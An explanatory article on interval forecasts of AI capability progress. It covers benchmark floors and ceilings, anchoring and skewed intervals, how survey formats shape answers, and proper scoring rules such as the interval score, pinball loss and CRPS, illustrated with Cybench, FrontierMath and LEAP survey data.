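# Anchoring and skewed intervals in expert forecasts of AI capability progress

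## What an interval forecast of AI progress is

An interval forecast of AI progress is a numerical prediction about AI systems that includes a range as well as a best guess. In a typical one, someone predicts that the best AI system will solve about 62% of the problems in a test by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that the true figure will fall between 50% and 85%. Research groups now regularly collect these forecasts from AI researchers, skilled forecasters and interested outsiders, and check them when the date arrives.

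Most of these are judgemental forecasts, meaning that a person weighs the evidence and chooses the numbers. In a statistical forecast, a formula produces them. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) gives chess as the classic success of a formula. The textbook authors Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs from 1965 onwards, extended the line, and correctly predicted that a program would overtake the human champion in 1997. Few AI tests offer thirty years of data. Leading ones often saturate (scores cluster near the maximum) within two years of release, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted mostly by language models and then checked by human researchers. Forecasters have to rely on judgement because these tests provide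 so little past data to extend.

### Benchmarks and how their scores move

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score AI systems. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) uses 40 tasks from four professional "capture the flag" contests, in which security teams race to exploit a deliberately vulnerable program and retrieve a secret string, the flag. A system scores 1 on a task if it submits the right flag and 0 otherwise. Its overall score is the share of the 40 tasks it solves, so possible scores are 2.5 percentage points apart. The best score is the highest that any AI system has reached by a given date, so it can't fall over time.

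Every benchmark has a floor and a ceiling, and they aren't always obvious. The floor is the score a system gets by guessing, which is 25% on a multiple-choice test with four options, practically zero on Cybench, and under 1% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems designed to make guessing useless. The ceiling is the highest score anyone could reach. On Cybench it's 100%, since at least one human team solved each task and Zhang and colleagues wrote a working solution for every one. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, cites estimates that 5 to 10% of the problems are faulty, which would put the practical ceiling at 90 to 95%. RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning engineering problems, uses a scale where the starting code scores 0 and a strong reference solution scores 1, but a system can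 score above 1. Averaging the estimated maximum for each problem gives a ceiling of about 1.82. Epoch AI found that some people had forecast scores above this ceiling, probably because they never considered it.

Computer science students completed 72.4% of the tasks on OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer chores. An AI system could score above this human level.

Between floor and ceiling, scores often rise slowly, then fast, then level off, following the "S-curve" that forecasters often invoke. The spread of difficulty in Cybench shows how this shape can arise. Zhang and colleagues rated each task by how long the fastest human team took to solve it. The times run from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes, with roughly the same number of tasks in each doubling of time. In the 2024 tests, AI systems succeeded in most attempts at tasks that had taken humans 11 minutes or less. Without hints,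 they failed every longer task.

Suppose, then, that an AI system solves every task up to some time limit and none beyond it, and that the limit doubles at a steady pace. Its score stays at zero until the limit reaches 2 minutes. After that, it solves about four more tasks with each doubling, or ten percentage points, until it solves them all after nine and a half doublings. Real systems sometimes fail easy tasks and sometimes manage hard ones, which rounds the two corners of this curve into an S. The curve would be steeper in the middle for a benchmark with mostly medium-difficulty tasks.

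This arithmetic assumes an idealised benchmark. Actual scores rise less smoothly, with jumps when a company releases a new model. In December 2024, the best score on FrontierMath went from 2% to about 24% when OpenAI announced o3. Scores also don't reliably keep rising steeply until they reach the top. Some forecasters expected this to happen on SWE-bench Verified in 2025, but the best score at the end of the year was 80.9%.

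### Building one forecast

In *AI 2025 Forecasts*, Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) ran a public survey from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 that included the question "What will be the best score on Cybench by December 31st 2025?" The resolution, the rule that decides which outcome counts, was based on the 40 tasks as published in August 2024, even if the benchmark changed later. The survey materials gave the best score so far as 35%, from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The US AI Safety Institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1, but the organisers didn't know of it at the time.

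A forecaster might begin by turning the percentage into tasks. A score of 35% means that 14 of the 40 tasks have been solved and 26 remain, the hardest of which took the best human team a full day. The forecaster might then estimate how many of the 26 will be solved within a year, based on recent progress and news such as o3, which arrived halfway through the survey. The estimate also depends on whether anyone will run the test and publish the result, because unpublished scores don't count.

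Suppose the forecaster settles on 25 tasks, or 62.5%. This is their median forecast, meaning they think the outcome is about as likely to land above it as below. It is close to the survey respondents' group figure of 62%. That figure is the median of the respondents' individual medians, as AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* explains.

A central estimate doesn't show how sure the forecaster is. The forecaster can work this out by spreading 100% of probability over the possible outcomes. A prediction market on the same question, *What will be the best score on Cybench by December 31st 2025?*, divided the 40 tasks into six bands. The example below uses those bands, with probabilities invented for illustration.

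| Best score | Tasks solved | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47.5% or less | 0–19 | 10% | 10% |
| 50% to 60% | 20–24 | 35% | 45% |
| 62.5% to 72.5% | 25–29 | 30% | 75% |
| 75% to 85% | 30–34 | 15% | 90% |
| 87.5% to 97.5% | 35–39 | 8% | 98% |
| 100% | 40 | 2% | 100% |

The running total gives the quantiles, which are the scores below which given shares of the probability fall. It passes 50% at the bottom of the third band, so the median is 25 tasks. This forecaster gives a 10% chance to a score under 50% and a 10% chance to one over 85%. These scores are the 10th and 90th percentiles, and the range between them is the 80% interval. If the probability is spread evenly inside each band, the 25th and 75th percentiles are 55% and 72.5%, and the range between them is the 50% interval.

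In the real survey, the interval was optional. Epoch AI counted 130 people who gave a valid one, out of the 345 who answered the Cybench question. A person's interval shows how unsure that person is, which is different from how much a group disagrees. For example, a hundred people could all forecast 62% and each be very unsure of it.

The actual score was 82%, though it came from Anthropic's version of the test, which had only 39 of the 40 tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 32 of the 39.

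### Calibration, anchors and lopsidedness

One outcome can't show whether an 80% interval was good, because even a careful forecaster should miss with one in five. Intervals have to be judged over many separate questions. *Coverage* is the share of a forecaster's intervals that contained the outcome. *Calibration* is the agreement between stated probabilities and how often things happen, so calibrated 80% intervals have coverage of about 80%. A forecaster whose 80% intervals contain the outcome only half the time is showing *overprecision*, which means the intervals are too narrow for what the forecaster knows. Intervals can also be too wide. Answering "0 to 100%" to every question about Cybench scores guarantees full coverage but gives no information about the score.

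An *anchor* is a starting value from which a forecaster adjusts too little. The latest score is the obvious candidate. If people made their Cybench forecasts by adding to the organisers' outdated figure of 35%, that figure probably lowered their forecasts, since adding the same amount to 45% would have given a higher number. But a forecast close to the latest score isn't proof of anchoring, because progress is sometimes slow and the forecaster then has good reason to stay near the current value.

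*Asymmetric error* and *interval skew* are easy to confuse because both involve lopsidedness. Asymmetric error occurs when a forecaster misses the actual outcomes more often, or by more, on one side than on the other. An interval is skewed if its two ends lie at unequal distances from the median, which can be seen as soon as the forecast is made. The invented Cybench forecast has an upward skew because its lower end is 12.5 points below the median and its upper end is 22.5 points above it.

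Skewed intervals and biased forecasts can each occur without the other. If a forecaster's intervals always extend exactly ten points either side of the median, but nine outcomes in ten land above the median, the errors are badly lopsided even though the intervals are symmetric. Another forecaster's intervals might all extend further upwards than downwards. If, over many questions, half the outcomes land above the median and a tenth fall beyond each end, that skew is correct. This forecaster's upward misses will still tend to be larger than the downward ones, because the high outcomes are more spread out, so a difference in the size of misses isn't by itself a sign of bias. Outcomes that keep landing above the median are a much better sign.

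A floor or ceiling on the outcome is one good reason for a skewed interval. On Cybench, the outcome had to lie between the existing best score and 100%. The median forecast of 62% left 27 points of room below it (17 for anyone who knew about the 45% score) and 38 above, so an upward skew was reasonable. On SWE-bench Verified, the group's median of 88% was close to the practical ceiling, so most of the room was below the median.

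The forecasting researcher Ajeya Cotra published forecasts for the end of 2026 on the blog Planned Obsolescence. She gave 20th and 80th percentiles, which form 60% intervals, and some of these are skewed upward and others downward. Her median for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $110 billion, with a range from $60 billion to $300 billion. Her median for the public's net view of AI, the share of optimists minus the share of pessimists, was +4 points, with a range from −10 to +8, and she noted that she saw more room on the downside.

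Whether her forecast for AI "time horizons" is skewed depends on the scale. The time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate. Her median was 24 hours, with a low end of 15 hours and a high end of roughly 40. In hours, the interval leans upwards, extending 9 below the median and about 16 above it. In ratios, it is almost even, since the median is 1.6 times the low end and the high end is about 1.7 times the median. Ratios are arguably the natural scale for a quantity that grows by doubling. The revenue forecast leans upwards on both scales.

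Cotra also expected progress to slow near saturation. Her forecast for an index that combines many benchmarks implied a FrontierMath score of about 85%, so she lowered it to perhaps 80%.

### Who makes these forecasts, and who needs the range

The forecasters range from AI scientists to members of the general public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* and its companion reports draw each month on LEAP, a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters. (Superforecasters are selected for high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments, usually on other subjects.) Gruetzemacher and colleagues counted twelve major surveys of experts and non-experts on AI's future between 2006 and 2020.

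The 421 participants in the survey that included the Cybench question were self-selected, and most came through posts on X and a newsletter. Nearly three-quarters reported some professional or academic experience in AI, but most of those had five years or less. Half expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030. In a large 2023 survey of published AI researchers, the corresponding year was 2047. A result from this group is therefore weak evidence of what "experts" in general believe, and its members may have been unusually inclined to forecast high scores.

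People who act on such forecasts need the interval because the outcome they are least prepared for is often not the middle one. For an official deciding how soon to strengthen a hospital network's defences, the invented forecast above gives a central estimate that AI systems will solve 62.5% of professional hacking tasks within the year, and a one-in-ten chance that they will solve more than 85%. The one-in-ten chance may well matter more to the decision. Sarma and colleagues argue for reading forecasts this way, although they write about the arrival of human-level AI, not benchmark scores. They compare it with defence planning, where officials prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on how probable it is, and they warn against building plans around a future merely because it seems comfortable and likely.

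They also think a range is not enough, because a decision-maker who knows that an event has a 20% chance still knows little about whether a policy would change that chance. They would like forecasters to answer conditional questions as well, such as how far AI will get if investment slows or if governments reach an agreement.

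## How the question and the answer format shape the interval

People who run forecasting surveys can measure a forecaster's uncertainty by fixing a probability and asking for scores, or by fixing the scores and asking for probabilities. Here are four ways of asking about the best Cybench score.

| Format | Question | What the forecaster supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Range at a stated confidence | Between which two scores are you 80% sure the best score will fall? | Two scores, chosen together |
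| Quantiles | Which score does the outcome have a 10% chance of falling below? A 50% chance? A 90% chance? | Three scores, chosen one at a time |
| Preset bins | How likely is a score from 50% to 60%? From 62.5% to 72.5%? And so on. | A probability for every bin, adding up to 100% |
| Range, then probability | Give a range. How likely is it to contain the best score? | Two scores, then one probability |

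A forecaster with a complete and consistent set of probabilities in mind would give matching answers to all four, but psychologists have found that people's actual answers don't match. Their experiments used quantities other than AI benchmarks, so they show how people handle the formats in general but don't measure how large the effect is for AI forecasts.

### Producing a range and judging one

The biggest difference is between asking people to produce a range and asking them to judge one. *Naïve Sampling and Format Dependence in Subjective Probability Calibration*, by Hansson, Juslin and Winman, sums up earlier findings, including those of Juslin, Wennerholm and Olsson (1999): people's probability judgements are often fairly realistic, but the same people become extremely overconfident when they produce an interval. Psychologists call this *format dependence*.

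*Subjective Probability Intervals* (2004) reports two experiments that tested this while holding the intervals constant. Participants were overconfident when they produced intervals for an uncertain quantity, but the overconfidence almost disappeared when participants judged how likely the same intervals were to contain the quantity. For example, someone might give 55% to 70% as an 80% interval for a Cybench score, but say "about half" when asked how likely the score is to fall in that range.

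With the last format in the table, the range may be just as narrow, but the probability attached to it is more believable. An interviewer who needs an 80% interval could show the forecaster a range, ask how likely it is to contain the outcome, and widen it until the forecaster's answer reaches 80%.

Hansson and colleagues explain the difference with their naïve sampling model, in which people recall a few similar cases and treat them as if they represented all such cases. Suppose a forecaster remembers how much the best score rose in a year on four comparable benchmarks, and uses the smallest and largest rise as the ends of a range. If the new benchmark is like the other four, its rise is equally likely to rank anywhere from first to fifth among the five. It falls outside the range if it ranks first or last, which happens 40% of the time. So the range has only 60% coverage, though it includes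 everything the forecaster can remember. With *n* remembered cases, the coverage is (*n* − 1)/(*n* + 1), so it takes nine cases to reach 80%.

The forecaster does better using the same four memories to judge a given range than to produce one. If asked whether the rise will be between 20 and 50 points, the forecaster can count how many of the four remembered rises fall in that range. That share is a rough estimate of the probability, but it's too high about as often as it's too low, so the errors largely cancel over many questions. The errors from producing ranges don't cancel, because a small sample usually misses the extremes.

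Asking for each end of the interval separately modestly reduced overprecision in Soll and Klayman (2004). Instead of requesting an 80% interval, they asked for a number that the true answer had a 90% chance of exceeding and a number that it had a 90% chance of falling below. Together, the two numbers still form an 80% interval. One plausible reason for the improvement is that the forecaster searches memory twice, once for reasons the answer might be low and once for reasons it might be high. Separate questions may also make it easier to give a lopsided interval, since a person who chooses both ends together can just add and subtract the same amount.

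### Probabilities for preset bins

Haran, Moore and Morewedge (2010) went further and had people consider every possible outcome. They divided the whole range of answers into bins, asked participants to give each bin a probability, and calculated an interval from these probabilities. In three experiments, these intervals showed much less overprecision than the ones people produced directly. People who had used the bins also did better when they later gave ordinary 90% intervals.

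But the choice of bins affects the answer. Fox and Clemen show in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* that people's probabilities lean towards an even spread over whatever bins the organiser offers. They call this *partition dependence*.

The prediction market on Cybench used six bins, and four of them covered scores of 62.5% or more. A forecaster who knew nothing about the question and gave each bin a one-sixth probability would have a median of around 73%. If the organisers had split the bottom bin in two and merged the top two, the same approach would have given a median of around 61%.

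Most forecasters have some idea of the answer, so the pull toward an even spread is weaker. The invented forecaster who gave the six bins 10%, 35%, 30%, 15%, 8% and 2% had an 80% interval from 50% to 85%. If those numbers are the forecaster's true belief, but the written answers are 70% true belief and 30% even spread, the bins get 12%, 29.5%, 26%, 15.5%, 10.6% and 6.4%. The upper end of the interval rises from 85% to about 93%, and the lower end drops slightly below 50%. The interval grows from 35 points to about 45, even though the forecaster's belief hasn't changed.

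This extra width is an improvement for people who usually give intervals that are too narrow. It may partly explain why bins reduce overprecision. If so, the benefit depends on choosing the bins sensibly. Bins that stop too early or crowd together at one end would skew the forecast.

### How LEAP asks

LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, mostly uses quantiles. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes roughly monthly surveys of five or six forecasting questions. In the first three rounds, 339 experts completed at least one survey: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The panel also included 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public.

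The institute looked for experts whom policymakers would be likely to consult, such as highly cited researchers and staff at leading AI companies. Employees of top AI labs made up 18% of the people invited but only 8% of those who responded. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement with a strong interest in AI risk, made up 14% of those invited and 28% of those who responded. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to match the invited group, and the main results barely changed.

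The FrontierMath question, for example, asked panelists for the highest accuracy any AI model would achieve by the start of 2026, 2028 and 2031. They gave a 25th, 50th and 75th percentile for each date, either by typing numbers or by dragging points on a chart. On the same page, they read a description of the benchmark and its three tiers of difficulty, along with the best result so far, which was listed as 19%. (OpenAI had announced a higher figure for o3, but the question relied on Epoch AI's own reports.) They also read who would decide the outcome and what would happen if Epoch AI changed the problems or stopped publishing scores. Showing panelists the latest score saves them looking it up, but it may also anchor their forecasts.

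Murphy and colleagues also raised any FrontierMath forecast below 19% to 19%, since the best score can't fall, and removed forecasts whose percentiles were out of order. These changes affected fewer than 1% of forecasts.

Experts earn $2,000 for a full year of surveys and superforecasters earn $1,000, while members of the public get $8 per survey. The institute adds prizes for accuracy and for well-argued explanations. It chose scoring rules under which people do best, on average, by reporting what they believe. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that prizes can weaken this incentive, because someone competing for a large top prize may gain by giving forecasts more extreme than their actual beliefs. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey, the median superforecaster 90 and the median member of the public 29.

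The range between a panelist's 25th and 75th percentiles leaves out half of the probability and doesn't show how far out it lies. Two panelists could both give benchmark scores of 50%, 62% and 75% as their three percentiles, while one thinks a score above 90% is almost impossible and the other gives it a one-in-six chance. To estimate the rest, Murphy and colleagues fit a smooth curve through each person's three numbers, and they warn that the results are less reliable in the tails. An 80% interval calculated from LEAP answers therefore depends partly on the researchers' choice of curve.

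The same group's answers can also produce different ranges, depending on how they are combined. LEAP asked what share of US working hours people would do with the help of generative AI in 2030. The experts' median forecast was 18%, and the range from the median of their 25th percentiles to the median of their 75th percentiles was 9% to 28%. This range reflects how unsure a typical expert was, but leaves out how much the experts disagreed with each other. When Murphy and colleagues combined all the experts' curves into one distribution, the middle half ran from 7.3% to 34.6%, which is more than 40% wider.

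### A date for a probability, or a probability for a date

Many AI forecasts are about when something will happen. A survey can ask "by what year is the chance 50%?" or "what is the chance by 2040?", and a consistent forecaster's answers to the two would not contradict each other. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. They asked, among other things, when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

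Grace and colleagues randomly split the researchers they surveyed in half. In the fixed-years half, each person gave the probability that a milestone would arrive within a given number of years, usually 10, 20 and 50. In the fixed-probabilities half, each person gave the number of years until the probability reached 10%, 50% and 90%. The team then fitted a curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves.

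In the 2023 survey, the probability reached 50% after 34 years (about 2057) in the fixed-years half and after 17 years (about 2040) in the fixed-probabilities half. The widely quoted date of 2047 combines the two halves with equal weight. Surveys in 2016 and 2022 also got later dates from the fixed-years version. Grace and colleagues don't know which version is more accurate.

The experiments on intervals offer only a hint. People in the fixed-probabilities half produced dates themselves, while people in the fixed-years half judged dates chosen by someone else. If format dependence applies here, the fixed-years answers should be less overconfident. But the 17-year gap is between the central estimates, and a better spread doesn't guarantee a better central estimate.

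Partition dependence alone doesn't explain the gap either. The years 10, 20 and 50 divide the future into four periods, and an even spread of probability over them would put the 50% point at 20 years. A pull towards an even spread could therefore move a forecast from 17 years to 20 at most, not to 34.

The description of the event made an even bigger difference. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every *task*, and others when machines would be able to do every *occupation*. The 50% dates were 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. Occupations consist largely of tasks, so the dates should arguably be close together, but the questions differed in other ways. Respondents asked about occupations first had to forecast when machines could do four specific jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, and name an occupation they thought would be among the last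 to be automated. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. Some respondents may also have been thinking about when employers would replace workers, although the question was about feasibility. Grace and colleagues couldn't tell which of these mattered.

The Forecasting Research Institute also asks for dates in its LEAP surveys. In one survey, it asked when at least three companies with five or fewer employees would each report a valuation of $10 billion or more. The median expert gave a 5% chance by the end of 2027 and a 50% chance by the end of 2032.

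In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for both a level and a date for the time horizon that the research organisation METR tracks. The survey used the horizon at 80% success, instead of the 50% in Cotra's forecast. That horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the median answers.

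| Group | Time horizon at the end of 2026 | Year it reaches 8 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |

Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in just over eight months means doubling about every seven months. At that pace, the time horizon would pass 8 hours in autumn 2027, but the median expert said 2030. The same calculation for the public gives the end of 2027, ten years before the date they gave. Some people may have expected progress to slow sharply after 2026, and a group's two medians can come from different people. Even so, the choice of question matters a lot to readers, because the superforecasters and the public differed by half an hour on the level and by nine years on the date.

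### A share of panelists reported as a probability

One question in LEAP's first survey led to a public dispute over what its answers meant. It described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI systems rival or surpass the best human workers, write prize-winning novels and compress years of research into days, weeks or months. Respondents estimated what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for progress by then.

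The experts' average answer for the rapid scenario was 23%. When Murphy and colleagues first published the results in November 2025, they wrote that the average expert saw a 23% *chance* of a world most like this scenario. Readers soon objected that the question had asked for a share of people, not a probability. The two can differ widely. For example, a pollster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may be almost certain that the candidate will win.

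The share of panelists an expert expects to choose "rapid" can differ a lot from the probability the expert gives to rapid progress. Suppose that probability is *p*, and the expert thinks 90% of panelists will choose "rapid" if it happens and 10% will if it doesn't. The expected share is then 0.9*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*), which equals 23% when *p* is about 16%. If the expert expects more disagreement, with 80% choosing "rapid" if it happens and 20% if it doesn't, the expected share is 23% when *p* is just 5%. The share equals the probability if the expert expects the panel to be unanimous and correct.

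The best answer also depends on the scoring. LEAP scores single-number estimates by squared error, which rewards giving the probability-weighted average of the possible outcomes. An expert who thinks there's a 23% chance that 90% of panelists will choose "rapid" and a 77% chance that 10% will should therefore answer about 28%. If LEAP used absolute error, the best answer would be the median, 10%. Few people are likely to have worked this out during the survey. At least one superforecaster said afterwards that he had misread the question, and others may have answered with their own probability of rapid progress, though it's no longer possible to tell how many did.

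The institute's researchers defended the design by arguing that people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, so a direct question about the scenarios would be hard to score. A question about panelists' choices can be scored by counting them. They also argued that a panel's collective view is more trustworthy than any one member's, and that the problem affected one question out of 18 without changing the report's main findings. But they accepted the criticism of the wording, and by early December 2025 they had corrected the report to say that the average expert expected 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario.

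The scenarios also drew criticism because even the slow one had AI handling about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and robots loading dishwashers in some homes. Respondents who expected less than that had no lower option. A report co-author replied that the "best matching" wording also covered slower progress, and that some people had said the slow scenario was already here. If panelists disagree that much about the present, they can expect the same progress and still choose different scenarios.

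LEAP's 2026 question about artificial general intelligence (AGI) is also judged by the panel, but it asks for a probability. It defines AGI as an affordable commercial system that outperforms top professionals at nearly all non-physical work. Panelists first gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. They then gave the year they expected this to happen, if it does.

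The experts' median probability that AGI would arrive before 2100 was 80%. Their median arrival year, assuming it did, was 2050. Together, the two medians give a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (half of 80%), not 50%. The experts' 75% point was 2065, which gives a 60% chance by then. The overall chance therefore reaches 50% between the two dates, in about 2057.

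## How interval forecasts are scored

Forecasters can easily game coverage, and not only by answering "0 to 100%" every time. To get exactly 80% coverage over ten questions, a forecaster can give that range for eight of them and an impossible one, such as 101% to 102%, for the other two. The forecasts would be worthless even though their coverage matched the stated confidence. A useful score also has to depend on how wide the intervals are.

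Giving separate credit for narrow intervals creates the opposite problem. Jiang, Hu and colleagues (2026) found this in their own scoring for *Investor's Last Exam*, a test of how well AI systems research company shares. One task asked for a revenue range for Amazon's cloud business. A language model's range missed the real figure but earned 15.8 points because it was narrow. The team then asked for an 80% interval and scored width and accuracy together. The model's revised interval also missed and earned no points.

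### The interval score

The usual way to combine width and accuracy is the interval score, which goes back to the statistician Robert Winkler in 1972. For an interval from *L* to *U* and an outcome *y*, the score is

(*U* − *L*) + (2/*a*) × max(0, *L* − *y*) + (2/*a*) × max(0, *y* − *U*)

Here *a* is the probability left outside the interval, which is 0.2 for an 80% interval, so 2/*a* is 10. The first term is the interval's width. The other two are penalties for outcomes below or above the interval, so at most one applies. The score for an 80% interval is therefore its width plus ten times any distance by which the outcome falls outside it. Lower scores are better.

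These are the scores of four intervals for the best Cybench score, which turned out to be 82%.

| 80% interval | Width | Penalty | Interval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% to 90% | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| 45% to 75% | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| 0% to 100% | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 55% to 70% | 15 | 120 | 135 |

The interval from 45% to 75% missed by 7 points and scored no better than the useless one from 0% to 100%. The narrowest interval scored worst because it missed by 12 points.

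The interval score is a *proper* scoring rule. Qin and Andriushchenko (2026), in *QuantSightBench*, a test of language models' numerical forecasts, define a proper rule as one where forecasters get the best expected score by reporting their true beliefs. (Tilmann Gneiting and Adrian Raftery gave the general theory of such rules in 2007.)

To see why a penalty of ten has this effect, suppose a forecaster is considering raising the upper end of an 80% interval by one point. The extra width always worsens the score by one, but it reduces the penalty by ten if the outcome lies above the new end. Raising the end therefore improves the expected score as long as the outcome has more than a 10% chance of being higher, so the forecaster should stop at their 90th percentile. By the same reasoning, the lower end belongs at the 10th percentile. If the penalty were only five, the best endpoints would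 be the 20th and 80th percentiles, whatever the instructions asked for.

The invented Cybench forecast from earlier shows how much worse a forecaster's expected score gets when they report an interval they don't believe. The forecast had a median of 62.5% and an 80% interval from 50% to 85%. The table gives the average score this forecaster should expect from each of four possible answers, if their beliefs are right. The calculation spreads the probability evenly within each band and starts the lowest band at 35%, because the best Cybench score couldn't fall.

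| Interval given | What it is | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% to 85% | The forecaster's true 80% interval | 52.8 |
| 45% to 80% | Equally wide, but centred on the median | 55.4 |
| 35% to 100% | Every possible outcome | 65.0 |
| 55% to 72.5% | The forecaster's 50% interval | 69.3 |

An overprecise forecaster who gives the 50% interval as if it were an 80% interval adds more than 16 points to their score on average, which is worse than covering every possible outcome. Removing the skew adds less than 3 points. Missing by a single Cybench task adds 25, so luck on one question easily hides a difference of 3. An organiser would need many questions to tell from interval scores that a forecaster's intervals leaned the wrong way.

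The penalty for each unit by which the outcome misses the interval also depends on the stated probability. It's 4 for a 50% interval such as LEAP's, 5 for a 60% interval such as Cotra's, and 20 for a 90% interval. If the outcome is 82%, a range from 45% to 75% scores 58 as a 50% interval, 100 as an 80% interval and 170 as a 90% interval. Average scores therefore aren't comparable between surveys that ask for intervals with different probabilities.

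An organiser cannot simply add scores for percentages to scores for dollars. Answers in QuantSightBench range from fractions to hundreds of thousands, so a raw average would mostly reflect the questions with the largest answers. Qin and Andriushchenko take the logarithm of the outcome and of both ends of the interval before applying the formula. The score then measures widths and misses as ratios and remains proper.

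For example, the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI reached $30.4 billion at the end of 2025. An 80% interval of $10 billion to $25 billion would score 0.92 for width (the natural logarithm of 2.5) and 1.96 for the miss, for a total of 2.87 (the parts are rounded). An interval of $8 billion to $40 billion would score 1.61. The log version doesn't work if the answer can be zero, as it can be on a new and very hard benchmark.

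In the QuantSightBench tests, the language models ranked differently on coverage than on interval score. The 90% intervals from OpenAI's GPT-5.1 contained the outcome slightly less often than the newer GPT-5.4's (74.6% against 75.3%), but GPT-5.1 had the better interval score. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a relatively poor score because its intervals were wide and still missed almost a third of the outcomes.

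### Scoring quantiles

Surveys like LEAP collect separate quantiles, and an organiser can score each one with the *quantile loss*, also known as the pinball loss. Suppose a forecaster gives *x* as the quantile at level *q*, where *q* is 0.9 for the 90th percentile. The loss is

- *q* × (*y* − *x*) if the outcome *y* is at or above *x*
- (1 − *q*) × (*x* − *y*) if the outcome is below *x*

For a forecast of the 90th percentile, the penalty is 0.9 if the outcome is one point above the forecast and 0.1 if it is one point below. The forecaster minimizes the expected penalty by choosing a number that the outcome has a 10% chance of exceeding.

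The ends of the interval from 45% to 75% are a 10th and a 90th percentile. If the outcome is 82%, the quantile loss is 0.1 × 37 = 3.7 for the lower end and 0.9 × 7 = 6.3 for the upper end. These losses add up to 10, and the interval score is 100. The interval score of an 80% interval is always ten times the sum of its two quantile losses.

The organiser learns nothing about the best guess from either end of the interval, but the median also has a quantile loss, which is half its distance from the outcome. A Cybench median of 62% was 20 points from the outcome, so its loss was 10.

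### Scoring a whole distribution

When a forecaster gives a probability for every possible outcome, as in the bin format, organisers usually choose among three proper rules.

The *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS) extends the quantile loss to the whole distribution by averaging it over all levels from 0 to 1 and doubling the result. It also equals the area under the squared gap between the forecaster's cumulative probability curve and a line that jumps from 0 to 1 at the outcome. This area is the integral of (*F*(*x*) − **1**[*x* ≥ *y*])² over *x*, where *F*(*x*) is the probability the forecaster gives to values up to *x*, *y* is the outcome, and **1**[*x* ≥ *y*] is 1 from the outcome upwards and 0 below it. If a forecaster gives just one number, the CRPS is its distance from the outcome.

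With an outcome of 82%, the invented Cybench forecast has a CRPS of 11.1. Its median, submitted as a single number, would score 19.5. The full forecast does better because it gives some probability to scores near 82%.

The *logarithmic score* is the logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to the actual outcome. Higher scores are better, and nothing else in the forecast affects the score. For a continuous quantity, organisers use the probability density at the outcome, which is roughly the probability per point of benchmark score.

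The *Brier score* is the most common score for yes-or-no questions. It's the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, counting yes as 1 and no as 0, so lower is better. In the AI Digest survey that included the Cybench question, the median forecaster gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for cybersecurity and a 30% chance that it would do so for biological, chemical and nuclear risks. Both happened, so the Brier scores are 0.16 and 0.49, compared with 0.25 for a forecast of 50%. For a question with several bins, the Brier score adds up the squared differences over all of them. Some sites convert the score to a scale that is easier to read. According to Epoch AI, 50% on ForecastBench, a continuously updated test of forecasting systems, corresponds to an uninformed guess and 100% to a perfect record.

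These rules differ a lot in how they treat a long upper tail. The invented forecast gave a 10% chance to Cybench scores above 85%, including 2% to a perfect 100%. Suppose a second forecaster agrees except that they think scores above 85% are impossible, so they move that 10% into the band from 75% to 85%. This shortens their 80% interval to 50%–80%. The table shows how both forecasts score on an ordinary outcome and an extreme one, with the logarithmic and Brier scores calculated from the six bands.

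| Rule | Outcome 62.5%, with tail | Outcome 62.5%, no tail | Outcome 100%, with tail | Outcome 100%, no tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval score | 35 | 30 | 185 | 230 |
| CRPS | 3.6 | 3.4 | 26.5 | 29.1 |
| Logarithmic score (higher is better) | −1.2 | −1.2 | −3.9 | minus infinity |
| Brier score | 0.652 | 0.685 | 1.212 | 1.285 |

The second forecaster's logarithmic penalty is infinite, because they gave zero probability to the outcome that happened. The CRPS is nearly the same for both forecasters, since both put most of their probability far below 100%. Their Brier scores are also close, and the Brier score doesn't depend on distance, so a band next to the right one counts as just as wrong as a band at the other end of the scale.

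The interval score depends on the upper tail only through the 90th percentile. Two forecasters who give the same interval, with a 90th percentile of 85%, would get the same score even if one put the top 10% of probability just above 85% and the other put it all at 100%. This may not matter much for benchmark scores, which have a ceiling, but it matters more for revenue or time horizons, where the top tenth of the distribution could extend to several times the 90th percentile.

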